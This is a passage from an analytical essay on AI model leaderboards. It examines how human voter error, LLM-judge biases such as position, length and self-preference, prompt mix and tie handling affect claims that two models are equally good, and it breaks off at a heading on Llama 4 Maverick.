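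The adjustment covers only claims that a search can settle, so it misses faulty reasoning and code that doesn't run. It also averages over claims, so a trivial error in a date counts as much as a dangerous error in a dose. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and cites this as a reason not to raise the weight above 25%, since the easiest way to avoid false claims is to say nothing useful.

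The default ranking still leaves out the adjustment, so a headline about two tied models is usually based on preference alone. Users can switch the adjustment on in a menu called "Corrections", but they can't change its 25% weight.

### Rising standards

Voters also become harder to please over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, such as versions a company had promised not to change. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

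Chen and colleagues think the rise happened because voters expected more as AI in general improved, though they can't tell whether voters raised their standards or read more closely. The rise was still 1.63 points a month after controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, so harder prompts don't seem to be the cause. Changes in who votes don't fully explain it either, because the same voters became harsher over time. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote.

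Votes for a winner were steadier, going to the stronger model 66.5% of the time in 2024 with no trend over the year. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell in the early months, when there were few votes.

The finding matters most for claims that compare models from different periods by how often people accept their answers. Across the whole site, "both are bad" received 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

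Ratings hold up better because they depend on which answer voters prefer, but if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie, more such votes pull every pair towards 50%. When voters pick a winner in 70% of votes and the stronger model gets 66.5% of those, it leads by 82 points. If they pick a winner in only 55% of votes and the stronger model's share of those stays the same, its lead shrinks to 64 points. Chen and colleagues found a fall of about this size for pairs of unchanged models in the first eight months of 2024.

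This would make older models look closer to each other the longer they stay on the site. The effect is probably smaller for new models, since voters reject their answers less often. Chen and colleagues measured the drift in "both are bad" votes on other unchanged pairs from the same month and subtracted it, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Their data stop in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising.

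### The case for trusting voters

Voters have strengths as judges. They know what they wanted because they wrote the prompt, and blind voting keeps a famous brand from openly swaying them. Chiang and colleagues reported that votes from Arena's crowd agreed well with expert raters' votes. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

Individual voters' mistakes matter less when there are thousands of votes. If voters recognise the right answer 74% of the time and neither model has an advantage in style, the more accurate model will eventually come out ahead, but the mistakes will make its lead smaller. So when two models have similar styles, a clear lead is better evidence that their accuracy differs than a tie is that their accuracy is equal.

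Another defence is that many buyers want to know which model people prefer. Arena argues that formatting and prose matter because chat depends on good communication. A company that runs a companion app or a writing assistant may lose customers if its answers are correct but unpleasant to read. Preference parity may be the right test for such a company, provided its customers resemble Arena's voters.

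The argument is weaker for work where mistakes show up later. A tenant may prefer a clear, friendly explanation of the notice period and discover weeks afterwards that it was wrong. Arena's users vote during the conversation, before they rely on the answer.

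## LLM judges and their win rates

Voters' tastes differ and partly cancel out in a large crowd, whereas a single LLM judge applies the same taste to every battle.

### From judge prompt to win rate

To produce a judged win rate, an evaluator writes a judge prompt containing the user's request, the two answers and instructions for comparing them. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, ask the judge to grade each answer from 1 to 10 for adherence to the request, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency. They subtract one answer's grades from the other's and average the six differences into one score for the battle.

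The judge then sees the same answers in the opposite order. If it puts answer A ahead by 0.3 when A comes first, but puts B ahead by 0.2 when B comes first, the battle counts as a tie. If the same answer is ahead both times, it wins. The win rate is the average over all prompts, with a tie counting as half a win. A model with 260 wins, 60 ties and 180 losses has a win rate of 290/500, or 58%.

In March 2023, LMSYS used a cruder measure to claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Both models answered 80 questions, and GPT-4 gave each answer a grade out of ten. Vicuna's grades totaled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation non-scientific.

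Comparing models by the ratio of their total grades makes them look close because even weak answers earn points. In the same evaluation, the LLaMA model that LMSYS trained on conversations to make Vicuna got 513 points before that training to Vicuna's 694, or 74% of Vicuna's "quality". Vicuna's total also changed with its opponent, from 638 against ChatGPT to 694 against LLaMA.

GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, so ChatGPT won the other 55%. If a tie counts as half a win, ChatGPT's win rate was between 55% and 77.5%, depending on how many of the 45% were ties. This corresponds to a lead of 35 to 215 Elo points.

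### Position, length and style

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. Google warns that judges can favour longer answers, be influenced by the order of the options, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and score related models more highly (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). They can also miss incorrect or unsafe answers.

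Two measurements of position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, seem to contradict each other. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found a position bias of at most 0.04, where zero means no bias. But The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a test of 27 models in which even the steadiest, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, changed its verdict 19.8% of the time when the answers swapped places.

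Even within a single test, a judge can have little overall bias towards the first answer and still give many verdicts that depend on the order. For example, if swapping the answers changes its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs, and it always picks the first answer on 11 of those and the second on 9, the two biases nearly cancel out.

Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders removes its lean toward one position. If its verdict changes with the order in 20 of 100 battles, those 20 become ties. A model that wins the other 80 by 48 to 32 then has a win rate of 58%, counting each tie as half a win, although it won 60% of the battles on which the judge was consistent.

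The effect of length depends on the judge. Soumik found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). All five judges usually rated a complete answer above a truncated version of it, so they weren't judging on length alone. Two models that tie under a GPT-4o judge could therefore have quite different win rates under a Gemini judge if one writes longer answers.

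Style had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. The bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University changed how answers were presented and had GPT-4o judge them again. It reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when they recast answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% when they changed the length, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since a list can be easier to use and a longer answer can contain more. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer judges may be more consistent.

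Better procedures help to some extent. Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias and got the best result by combining several of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Gemini agreed with the reference verdicts 71.0% of the time and cost about a fifteenth as much as Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed 69.5% of the time with the same methods.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 2026) reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses. The comparison with humans matters because a judge that often picks its own answers may simply write good ones.

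The figure is a ratio, so its effect on a win rate depends on how often people choose the model. A model that people choose in 30% of battles trails its rivals by 147 points. If the ratio holds, that model would choose its own answers in 51% of battles and look like its rivals' equal. The ratio can't hold for every model, because one that people choose 60% of the time would have to choose itself 102% of the time.

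Researchers disagree about how much of LLM judges' preference for their own answers is bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied tasks with checkable answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference reflects better answers. Harmful self-preference remained where the judge itself made mistakes on the task.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) examined those mistakes more closely in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A judge that can't solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer only because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, and it might vote for another model's wrong answer just as often. The researchers therefore compared how often judges did each. Over 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

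Some judges also favour models from their own family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated this bias from real differences in quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in their families. The bias may be weaker for other kinds of writing. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models judging stories favoured those from their own family only slightly.

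A leaderboard's operator can avoid the most obvious form of the problem by never using a judge for battles that involve models from the judge's own company. Using several judges from different companies has a similar effect, provided they don't all favor the same style.

### What judge errors do to a rating gap

Like voters' mistakes, a judge's random errors make two models look more alike. Let a be the chance that the judge agrees with the true verdict on a battle, and suppose that its errors don't depend on which model wrote which answer. Leaving ties aside, the judged win rate is

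judged win rate = a × true win rate + (1 − a) × (1 − true win rate)

If the true win rate is 60% and the judge is right 75% of the time, the judged win rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 55%. This shrinks the Elo gap from about 70 points to about 35. This table gives the results for other gaps with the same judge.

| True win rate | True gap in points | Judged win rate | Judged gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
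| 52.9% | 20 | 51.4% | 10 |
| 55.6% | 39 | 52.8% | 19 |
| 60% | 70 | 55% | 35 |
| 75% | 191 | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 382 | 70% | 147 |

If an equivalence test on this judge's verdicts shows a gap of less than 10 points, the true gap is therefore only known to be less than 20. To show that the true gap is less than 10, the evaluator has to use a margin of 5 points, which takes about 41,400 verdicts instead of 10,300. Judge verdicts are cheap, but each one needs a new prompt, because a judge asked again about the same answers mostly repeats its mistakes.

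An LLM judge's preference for its own answers can hide a real gap between models or create a false one. Suppose a judge picks its own answer on 10% of prompts regardless of quality and votes correctly on the rest. If its true win rate against a rival is 45%, its judged win rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.45, or 50.5%, so it appears level with the rival when it is about 35 Elo points behind. If the two models are equal, the same judge gives itself a 55% win rate, which is a false lead of about 35 points.

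LLM judges often show larger gaps between models than human voters do. Kargi and Salinas had eight judges each decide about 25,000 battles from Arena's records for 55 models, then compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. When both the judge and the human picked a winner, they agreed 71.9% to 77.5% of the time. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human votes, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but rated strong models too high and weak models too low. The average error was between 27.5 and 63.4 points, depending on the judge.

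This happens because human votes contain disagreement that a consistent judge removes. Suppose 60% of people would prefer model A's answer on every prompt. Human votes then give A a 60% win rate and a 70-point lead. A judge that picks the majority's preference on 75% of the prompts gives A a 75% win rate and a 191-point lead. This judge matches the majority's preference as often as the judge in the table matches the true verdict, but it widens the gap because it records narrow preferences as full wins.

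Stretching the gaps between models can't make unequal models look equal, so it is less of a danger to parity claims than random error or self-preference. But because of stretching, it is risky to treat a 50-point gap from an LLM judge as if it came from human votes.

### Correcting a judge with a sample of human votes

If people vote on some of the battles that a judge has decided, their votes can be used to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, develop this approach, which is known as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form the formula is

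corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all prompts + (human win rate − judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose an LLM judge compares two models on 10,000 prompts and gives the first a win rate of 56%. People vote on a random 500 of these prompts. On that sample, the judge gives the first model 57% and people give it 50%. The judge's figure is 7 points too high, so the corrected win rate on all 10,000 prompts is 49%.

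The correction removes the bias, whatever its cause, but adds uncertainty. If the judge and the people agree on 75% of the sample, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 500 human votes alone would give the same standard error, so the 10,000 judge verdicts do not make the estimate more precise.

Boyeau and colleagues get a more precise estimate from the same human votes by adjusting how much weight the judge's verdicts receive. In this example the best weight is about one half, which gives a corrected win rate of 49.5% with a standard error of about 2.0 points, the same precision as about 650 human votes alone. In experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, the method increased the effective number of human labels by up to 50%.

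Even with this saving, proving equivalence takes many human votes. For a 10-point margin, a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time would reduce direct human votes from 10,300 to about 7,700, but the evaluator would also need a much larger number of judge verdicts. The corrected figure measures whatever the human sample measures. To find out which model is more often right, the evaluator would need experts to check the sampled answers, since ordinary votes would bring back the voters' mistakes.

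### Equal win rates against a reference model

Two models with the same win rate against a reference model, or anchor, can still be unequal. Suppose Alder and Beech beat the anchor on the same 60 of 100 prompts and lose to it on the other 40. Both have a 60% win rate, but Beech could still beat Alder on all 100 prompts in a direct comparison, because the win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse each answer is than the anchor's.

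The choice of reference model changed most models' ranks in the study by Xu and colleagues. It also affects how well an LLM judge's ranking matches human votes. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. They compared each resulting ranking with Arena's ranking from human votes using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

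| Reference model | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (best) | 0.58 | 79% |
| Average of all 22 | 0.48 | 74% |
| o3 (worst) | 0.32 | 66% |

A random ranking would get about 50% of the pairs right. OpenAI's o3 was a poor reference because it was the strongest model in the set. It beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compare. Very weak reference models had the opposite problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend models of medium strength, which generally worked best.

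The reference accounts for only part of the disagreement. Rankings based on one reference agreed much better with the same judge's full tournament (average tau 0.90) than with Arena's voters (0.48). Part of the remaining difference must come from the judge's preferences and part from the prompts, because Arena-Hard consists of difficult requests and creative writing, while the human ranking covers everything users type.

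A benchmark of this size also produces many ties between models that differ. A prompt is informative about two models only if one does better against the reference than the other. With the references in this study, an average of 45% to 61% of prompts were informative. If one model comes out ahead on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That requires 1,012 to 1,372 prompts in total, and Arena-Hard has only 750. For three models or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing them directly with each other.

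### Predicting the human rating and its uncertainty

Kargi and Salinas try to predict what rating a new model would get from human voters, and to say how far off the prediction could be. Their first step deals with the stretched scale. Instead of recording each battle as a win or a loss, they convert the judge's score difference s into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

β is estimated from battles in which people also voted, excluding those that involve the new model. It ranges from 0.36 to 0.60, depending on the judge. With a β of 0.5, an average lead of half a grade counts as a 56% chance of winning, and a lead of four grades as 88%. The human votes support counting a larger lead as a higher chance of winning, since people agreed with the judges 53% of the time when the scores were close and 85% of the time when they differed by more than four grades.

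Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these probabilities instead of wins and losses reduced its average error relative to the human ratings from 45.9 points to 17.9, while the order of the models hardly changed.

The second step, split conformal prediction, estimates the uncertainty from past errors. In their test, Kargi and Salinas took 27 models with both a human and a judged rating and divided the size of each model's error by the standard error of its judged rating. To cover 90% of cases, they multiplied the 26th smallest ratio by the new model's standard error. If that ratio were 3 and the new model's standard error 12 points, the interval would be ±36 points.

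The method makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it requires that the new model resemble the earlier ones. A new family of models or a different set of prompts can break the guarantee. The 90% guarantee also holds only on average across models, so the intervals could fail more often for a particular kind of model. Kargi and Salinas note that their method does not remove a judge's preference for models from its own family.

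The intervals contained the human rating for 92% to 96% of the test models. With the best judge, they were typically 74 points wide (about ±37), compared with 212 points when the same judge's battles were counted as plain wins or losses. However, only 39 points separated first place from 22nd on Arena's board of 22 November 2026, so a judged rating of this kind could show that a new model belongs near the top of the leaderboard without showing which of the leading models it matches.

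### Arena's AutoEval scores

On 30 July 2026, Arena (2026) began publishing ratings for new models before enough people had voted on them. These AutoEval scores come from a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of its users' votes to give any answer a single score. The method differs from that of Boyeau and colleagues, despite the similar name.

To rate a new model, Arena samples prompts and answers from live battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the new model wins. Arena then fits these probabilities together with the human votes on other models. The leaderboard marks the score as "AutoEval" until enough human votes arrive to check it.

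Arena tested the method on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier data. The ranking correlation with the live scores was above 0.98, but this is little help in judging parity because models hundreds of points apart are easy to rank. The results for pairs are more useful. AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15.

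These results are much more precise than those of Kargi and Salinas, probably in part because Arena's reward model learned directly from Arena's voters. Arena reports that the model predicts their votes 8% to 10% more accurately than leading LLM judges such as GPT-5.

A reward model trained to predict votes also learns the voters' mistakes. When voters miss the only correct answer, training does not reward the model for preferring that answer. An AutoEval tie is a good forecast that people will choose two models about equally often, so it is evidence of preference parity.

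### Judged leaderboards and the choice of judge

Changing the judge can turn a large lead into a tie. Kargi and Salinas cite the Arena-Hard leaderboard in May 2026, where Google's Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79.0% against the reference model with one judge and 49.1% with another. The change moved it from second place to eighth. Those win rates are equivalent to a lead of 230 Elo points and a deficit of 6. The published margins of error were only 2 and 2.5 percentage points because they cover the choice of prompts but not the choice of judge.

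Artificial Analysis runs a leaderboard called GDPval-AA, in which models prepare documents, spreadsheets and presentations for work tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. An LLM judge compares the results in pairs, and a statistical model converts its verdicts into ratings. Concluding from equal ratings that two models are equally good at office work assumes that the judge notices what a client would notice. A judge that favours good presentation may miss a wrong formula in a neatly formatted spreadsheet.

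## The prompt mix and tied votes

Whether people or language models cast the votes, a rating averages over the prompts that happened to come in. Suppose that a share s of the battles between models A and B are about coding. A's overall win rate is then

win rate = s × (win rate on coding prompts) + (1 − s) × (win rate on other prompts)

If A usually wins on coding and B usually wins on everything else, the share of coding prompts, s, determines which of them leads. The leader can change even if both models stay the same.

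### Two boards with different leaders

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 rank in opposite order on two leaderboards. In the week to 22 November 2026, Carbon led Arena's text board by 1527 to 1503. Fable 5.2 led the front-end development board, which covers web pages, by 1824 to 1769, according to IT之家.

| Board | Leader | Lead in points | 95% interval for the lead | Leader's expected win rate |
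|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Carbon | 24 | 11 to 37 | 53.4% |
| Front-end development | Fable 5.2 | 55 | 33 to 77 | 57.8% |

Neither result is a statistical tie. IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores across boards. Each board has its own scale, so a score of 1824 on one is not better than 1527 on another. Win rates don't depend on a board's scale, so they can be used in the formula above.

| Share of front-end prompts | Carbon's expected win rate | Leader |
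|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.4% | Carbon by 24 points |
| 10% | 52.3% | Carbon by 16 |
| 30% | 50.1% | Level |
| 50% | 47.8% | Fable 5.2 by 15 |
| 100% | 42.2% | Fable 5.2 by 55 |

The break-even share is 30.5%, although the margins of error in the four scores allow anything from about 16% to 45%. A company whose work is 30% front-end development could truthfully report that its staff choose the two models equally often, even though they clearly prefer one for web pages and the other for everything else.

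The calculation is approximate. Some text prompts also ask for web code, and the two boards may attract different people. Fable 5.2 ran at different reasoning settings, Max on the text board and xHigh on the front-end board. Settings can't explain every such change, though. Carbon's lead over Moonshot's Kimi K3 grows from 39 points on text (a 55.6% win rate) to 110 on front-end development (65.3%), and each model has the same setting on both boards.

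### Who sends the prompts, and which ones count

Arena's prompts come from whoever visits the site, so nobody designs the mix. Jung and colleagues sorted votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that programming and software development made up about 30% of the prompts, which they attribute to the many developers and AI practitioners among the users. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* reports a similar share for software and IT, at 28%, along with 25% for writing and language and 17% for the sciences, with some prompts in more than one category. Scale Labs, which studied 108,176 prompts from Scale AI's rival leaderboard, found that people in different professions use language models differently.

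Some visitors test the models rather than ask for help. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 2.1% of the prompts were a version of "hi", and questions such as how many r's there are in "strawberry" became more common when a new model came out. Jung and colleagues counted the strawberry question 205 times in their data. Trick questions may make up a larger share of a new model's first few thousand votes than of the votes for a model that has been on the site for a year.

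Arena removes some of the repetition. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, May 2024) describes a limit of 25 copies for each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings, which removed 8.6% of the votes. In July 2025 Arena extended the limit to the most frequent 0.5% of prompts and removed about 10%. The newer method counts identical prompts, so it probably misses reworded versions of the strawberry question. Arena also discards image requests sent to text models.

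Arena made a larger change to the mix on 12 May 2026, when it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles. It has turned 10% of ordinary chats into battles since March. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding or detailed instructions.

Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have ratings of 1503, which passed an equivalence test at a 10-point margin. But Opus 4.6 has been collecting votes since February 2026 and Fable 5.2 joined the board in November, so their ratings average over different prompts. This complicates the comparison because Arena's fit adjusts for differences in the opponents a model has met but not for differences in the prompts.

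### Category leaderboards and Arena Expert

Arena's main remedy is to compute separate ratings for subsets of its votes. The post in which Li and colleagues limited the number of greetings also introduced a leaderboard for hard prompts. A language model checked more than a million prompts against seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and the need for problem-solving, and a prompt counted as hard if it met at least six. For example, "Hello" met none, while a request for a lettuce-growing solution with precise amounts of each nutrient met six. Meta's small Llama 3 8B rated about the same as an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall, but well below it on the hard ones.

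About 20% of prompts were hard by this definition in May 2024, and about a third were in November 2025, when LMArena introduced a narrower category called Arena Expert. A language model classifies each prompt by whether an expert in the field probably wrote it, and 5.5% of prompts qualify.

Expert prompts separate the leading models more than prompts of all kinds do. LMArena sampled the same number of votes from each category, because small samples spread scores out by chance. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on prompts of all kinds, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. A model at the top of the range would beat one at the bottom 58% of the time across all prompts and 62% of the time on expert ones.

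Some pairs of models shift much more than the averages. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* (December 2025) compares the general and expert ratings of 139 models, with style control applied to both.

| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Expected win rate of Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.3% | 64.7% |

Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 look about equal on general prompts. If 5.5% of those prompts are expert ones, Opus 4.5 must be winning about 48.4% of battles on the rest, which puts it 11 points behind there. The near-tie thus comes from Opus 4.5 trailing slightly on most prompts and leading by a lot on a few. If 10% of the prompts were expert ones, the two ratings would be equal.

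Arena also compared 42 "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, with 97 that don't. It calculated each model's expert advantage, which is its expert score minus its general score. The median was +15 for thinking models and −9 for the others. If a typical model of each kind tied on general prompts, the thinking model would lead by 24 points on expert prompts, which corresponds to a 53.4% win rate.

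Thinking may not cause the whole difference. The non-thinking group includes Google's open Gemma models, with advantages between −33 and −70, and members of the older GPT-4 family. Opus 4.5 had a larger advantage without thinking (+85) than with it (+52).

A leaderboard can also reweight its prompts instead of filtering them. LMArena refitted the ratings so eight occupational categories, from software to medicine, counted equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450, five points ahead of the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1. On the Expert board of the same date, Opus 4.1 led Gemini by 19 points, with a margin of error of about 21 on that gap. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest ranked seventh with equal weights but missed the top 30 on the Expert board.

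Equal weights are no more neutral than the natural mix, since few people split their work evenly between law and mathematics. Jung and colleagues built a tool that recalculates the ranking using the categories and weights each user chooses. In their data, the ranking for home maintenance agreed closely with the overall ranking (a rank correlation above 0.93), but the ranking for data processing agreed much less (0.60). No Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The Chinese model MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

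Narrower categories have fewer votes, so their ratings are less certain. On the first Expert board, the top two models scored 1501 ±26 and 1484 ±17, so the gap between them was 17 ±31. Ratings this uncertain can reveal a 105-point difference, like the one between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, but they can't establish equivalence within 10 points. The categories with enough votes to show parity may not have the right prompts for testing difficult work.

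### What a tied vote can mean

Prompts also affect how many battles end without a winner. A tie normally counts as half a win for each model in the rating, but voters have several reasons for not choosing.

A tie gives real support to a claim of equal ability only when both models answer a demanding question equally well, and even then only for that kind of question. Almost every model can name the capital of France, so a tie on that question is no evidence of how the two would compare on anything harder.

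A voter may also reject both answers. When two models both fail to prove a theorem, one may still have come much closer than the other. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for code that counts both "tie" and "both bad" as half a win for each model.

In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Arena's Gostev (2026) tracked how often voters rejected both answers in battles between the 25 strongest models of each period. The share was 17% to 20% before reasoning models appeared and has recently been about 9%. For software prompts from experts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Chen and colleagues found that the share rose for pairs of unchanged models, because voters became harder to please. Gostev followed the best models of each period, which seem to have improved faster than voters' expectations rose. Gostev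 adds that the prompts have also changed, so the trend doesn't come from a fixed test.

Finally, the voter may not be able to tell which answer is better. This can happen with long programs, because people often misjudge code they haven't run. Zhuo and colleagues therefore run the code from both models and let voters try the results. In one example, a voter can't tell from the source code which of two gallery websites is better, but sees on opening them that only one works properly. A tie based on the source code alone would have reflected the voter's inability to judge the code, not the quality of the programs.

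### What ties depend on

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ties show that two models are equally good. They used 106,000 Arena battles from text chat, 24,000 from web search and 30,000 about images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each set were ties.

Their first experiment went through the battles in date order. A rating system predicted each result as a win, a loss or a tie from the two models' current ratings, then updated those ratings with the actual result. The researchers did this with four rating systems, including Elo and an online version of Bradley-Terry, then repeated it without updating the ratings after ties. If ties carried useful information about strength, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

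Prediction accuracy rose slightly, by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill, even though the systems still had to predict the ties. On the search battles, for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy went from 46.3% to 47.3%. Dropping the same number of battles at random made no difference, so the gain did not come merely from using less data. Arena no longer uses online ratings, and the effect on its batch fit could differ.

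In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0, such as questions with one factual answer. For example, if 35% of other battles ended in ties, about 48% of battles on the easiest prompts would. Most other levels of difficulty and subjectivity made no significant difference to the likelihood of a tie, so difficulty is linked to ties mainly on very easy prompts.

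Models with very different ratings tied about as often as closely rated ones, except in the 10% of battles with the largest rating gaps, where ties were 4% to 11% less likely. Near-copies of one model do tie more often, but that is because their answers are similar. Tang and colleagues conclude that ties depend more on the prompt than on whether the models are equally good. A high share of ties between two models is therefore weak evidence of parity.

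### How a tie changes the rating gap

Suppose 70% of the prompts people send are so easy that both models answer them well, and all of these battles end in ties. On the other 30%, model A wins 65% of the time and there are no ties. Counting a tie as half a win, A's overall win rate is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.65, or 54.5%, a lead of 31 Elo points. On the hard prompts alone, A leads by 108 points.

Easy prompts shrink A's measured lead. With the same 65% win rate on the hard prompts, A would lead by 53 points if half the battles were ties and by 10 points if 90% were. The 10-point lead would almost exactly match the equivalence margin, even though A wins nearly two out of three battles on the prompts where the models differ.

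One response is to leave ties out, as Arena does in an alternative version of its text board. In this example, doing so recovers the 108 points, because all the ties are on easy prompts. But it also discards ties that show equal quality. If two models give equally good answers to 95 hard questions, and A wins four of the other five, leaving out ties gives A an 80% win rate and a lead of 241 points.

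Roger Davidson, a statistician, proposed a model in 1970 that treats a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. Let u and v be 10^(rating/400) for models A and B. Davidson's model is

P(A wins) = u / (u + v + t√(uv))

P(tie) = t√(uv) / (u + v + t√(uv))

The probability that B wins has v in the numerator. The parameter t sets how common ties are, and when t is zero the model becomes Bradley-Terry. Among battles that have a winner, A's odds of winning are still u to v.

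| How the fit treats ties | A's lead in the example |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 31 points |
| Left out | 108 points |
| Davidson's model, with t fitted to this pair alone | 108 points |
| Davidson's model, with t set so that 35% of even battles are ties | 48 points |

A leaderboard would normally fit one value of t for all its models, as in the last row. That value can't account for a pair that ties 70% of the time, so the extra ties count as evidence that A and B are close.

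If 35% of battles between evenly matched models are ties, Davidson's model predicts 34% for models 100 points apart and 32% for models 200 points apart. Tang and colleagues would therefore have found a nearly flat share of ties even if ties did depend on how close the models are, because most rating gaps on Arena are too small to change the share much. The result on easy prompts doesn't have this problem.

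No treatment of ties can undo the dilution completely, because voters often pick a winner when the answers are about equally good, as they did in 56% of the mathematics battles with two right answers. If voters in the example picked winners at random in the same share of the easy battles, leaving out the ties would give A a lead of only 45 points. Nothing in the record would distinguish the random votes from the others. Since May 2026, some Arena battles can't end in ties, because Arena uses a vote from a converted chat only if the user chose one of the answers.

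Selecting prompts avoids this difficulty if the selection depends only on the prompt, as in Arena Expert. Leaving out ties selects by the result of the vote, which keeps the arbitrary choices and discards real evidence of equality.

### Are everyday prompts the right ones?

Most people ask chatbots easy questions, so the 31-point lead is arguably the accurate figure, and the 108-point lead describes performance on prompts few users ever send. This is a good argument for a company that runs a general chat service. Its customers will notice a difference between two models only when they send prompts that reveal one, so the company needs the average over all the prompts its customers send.

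Arena's prompts are not a sample of everyday use. Nearly a third are about programming, some are trick questions, and Arena decides which duplicates to remove. The company would do better to weight the categories by its own customers' requests, which might favor either Carbon or Fable 5.2.

An average also weights every prompt equally. Someone might ask a chatbot for 95 recipes and film suggestions in a year and for help with five tax or medical questions. If two models cost the same and are equally good at the first 95, that person should choose the one that is better at the other five. People may also avoid asking hard questions because they expect poor answers, so the present mix of prompts may partly reflect what earlier models could do.

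The defence also doesn't fit the claims people most often make from close ratings. Stanford HAI, for example, described the gap between American and Chinese models as effectively closed. That claim is about what the models can do, and battles on easy prompts have little bearing on that.

A parity claim based on votes should therefore include the prompt mix, the date, and how the rating counts ties. It should also include the result, with its margin of error, on prompts hard enough to separate the models. For Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, the claim would be that in December 2025 Arena's voters chose them about equally often across all text prompts, but favoured Opus 4.5 by about 65 to 35 on the prompts that experts seemed to have written, which were one in 18.

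## Which variant was rated, and how it was chosen

Parity claims are usually about a product, such as Claude Opus 4.5, but voters rate a particular configuration of it. Customers may get a different configuration, or the company may have picked the rated one because it scored best among several.

### The case of Llama 4 Maverick

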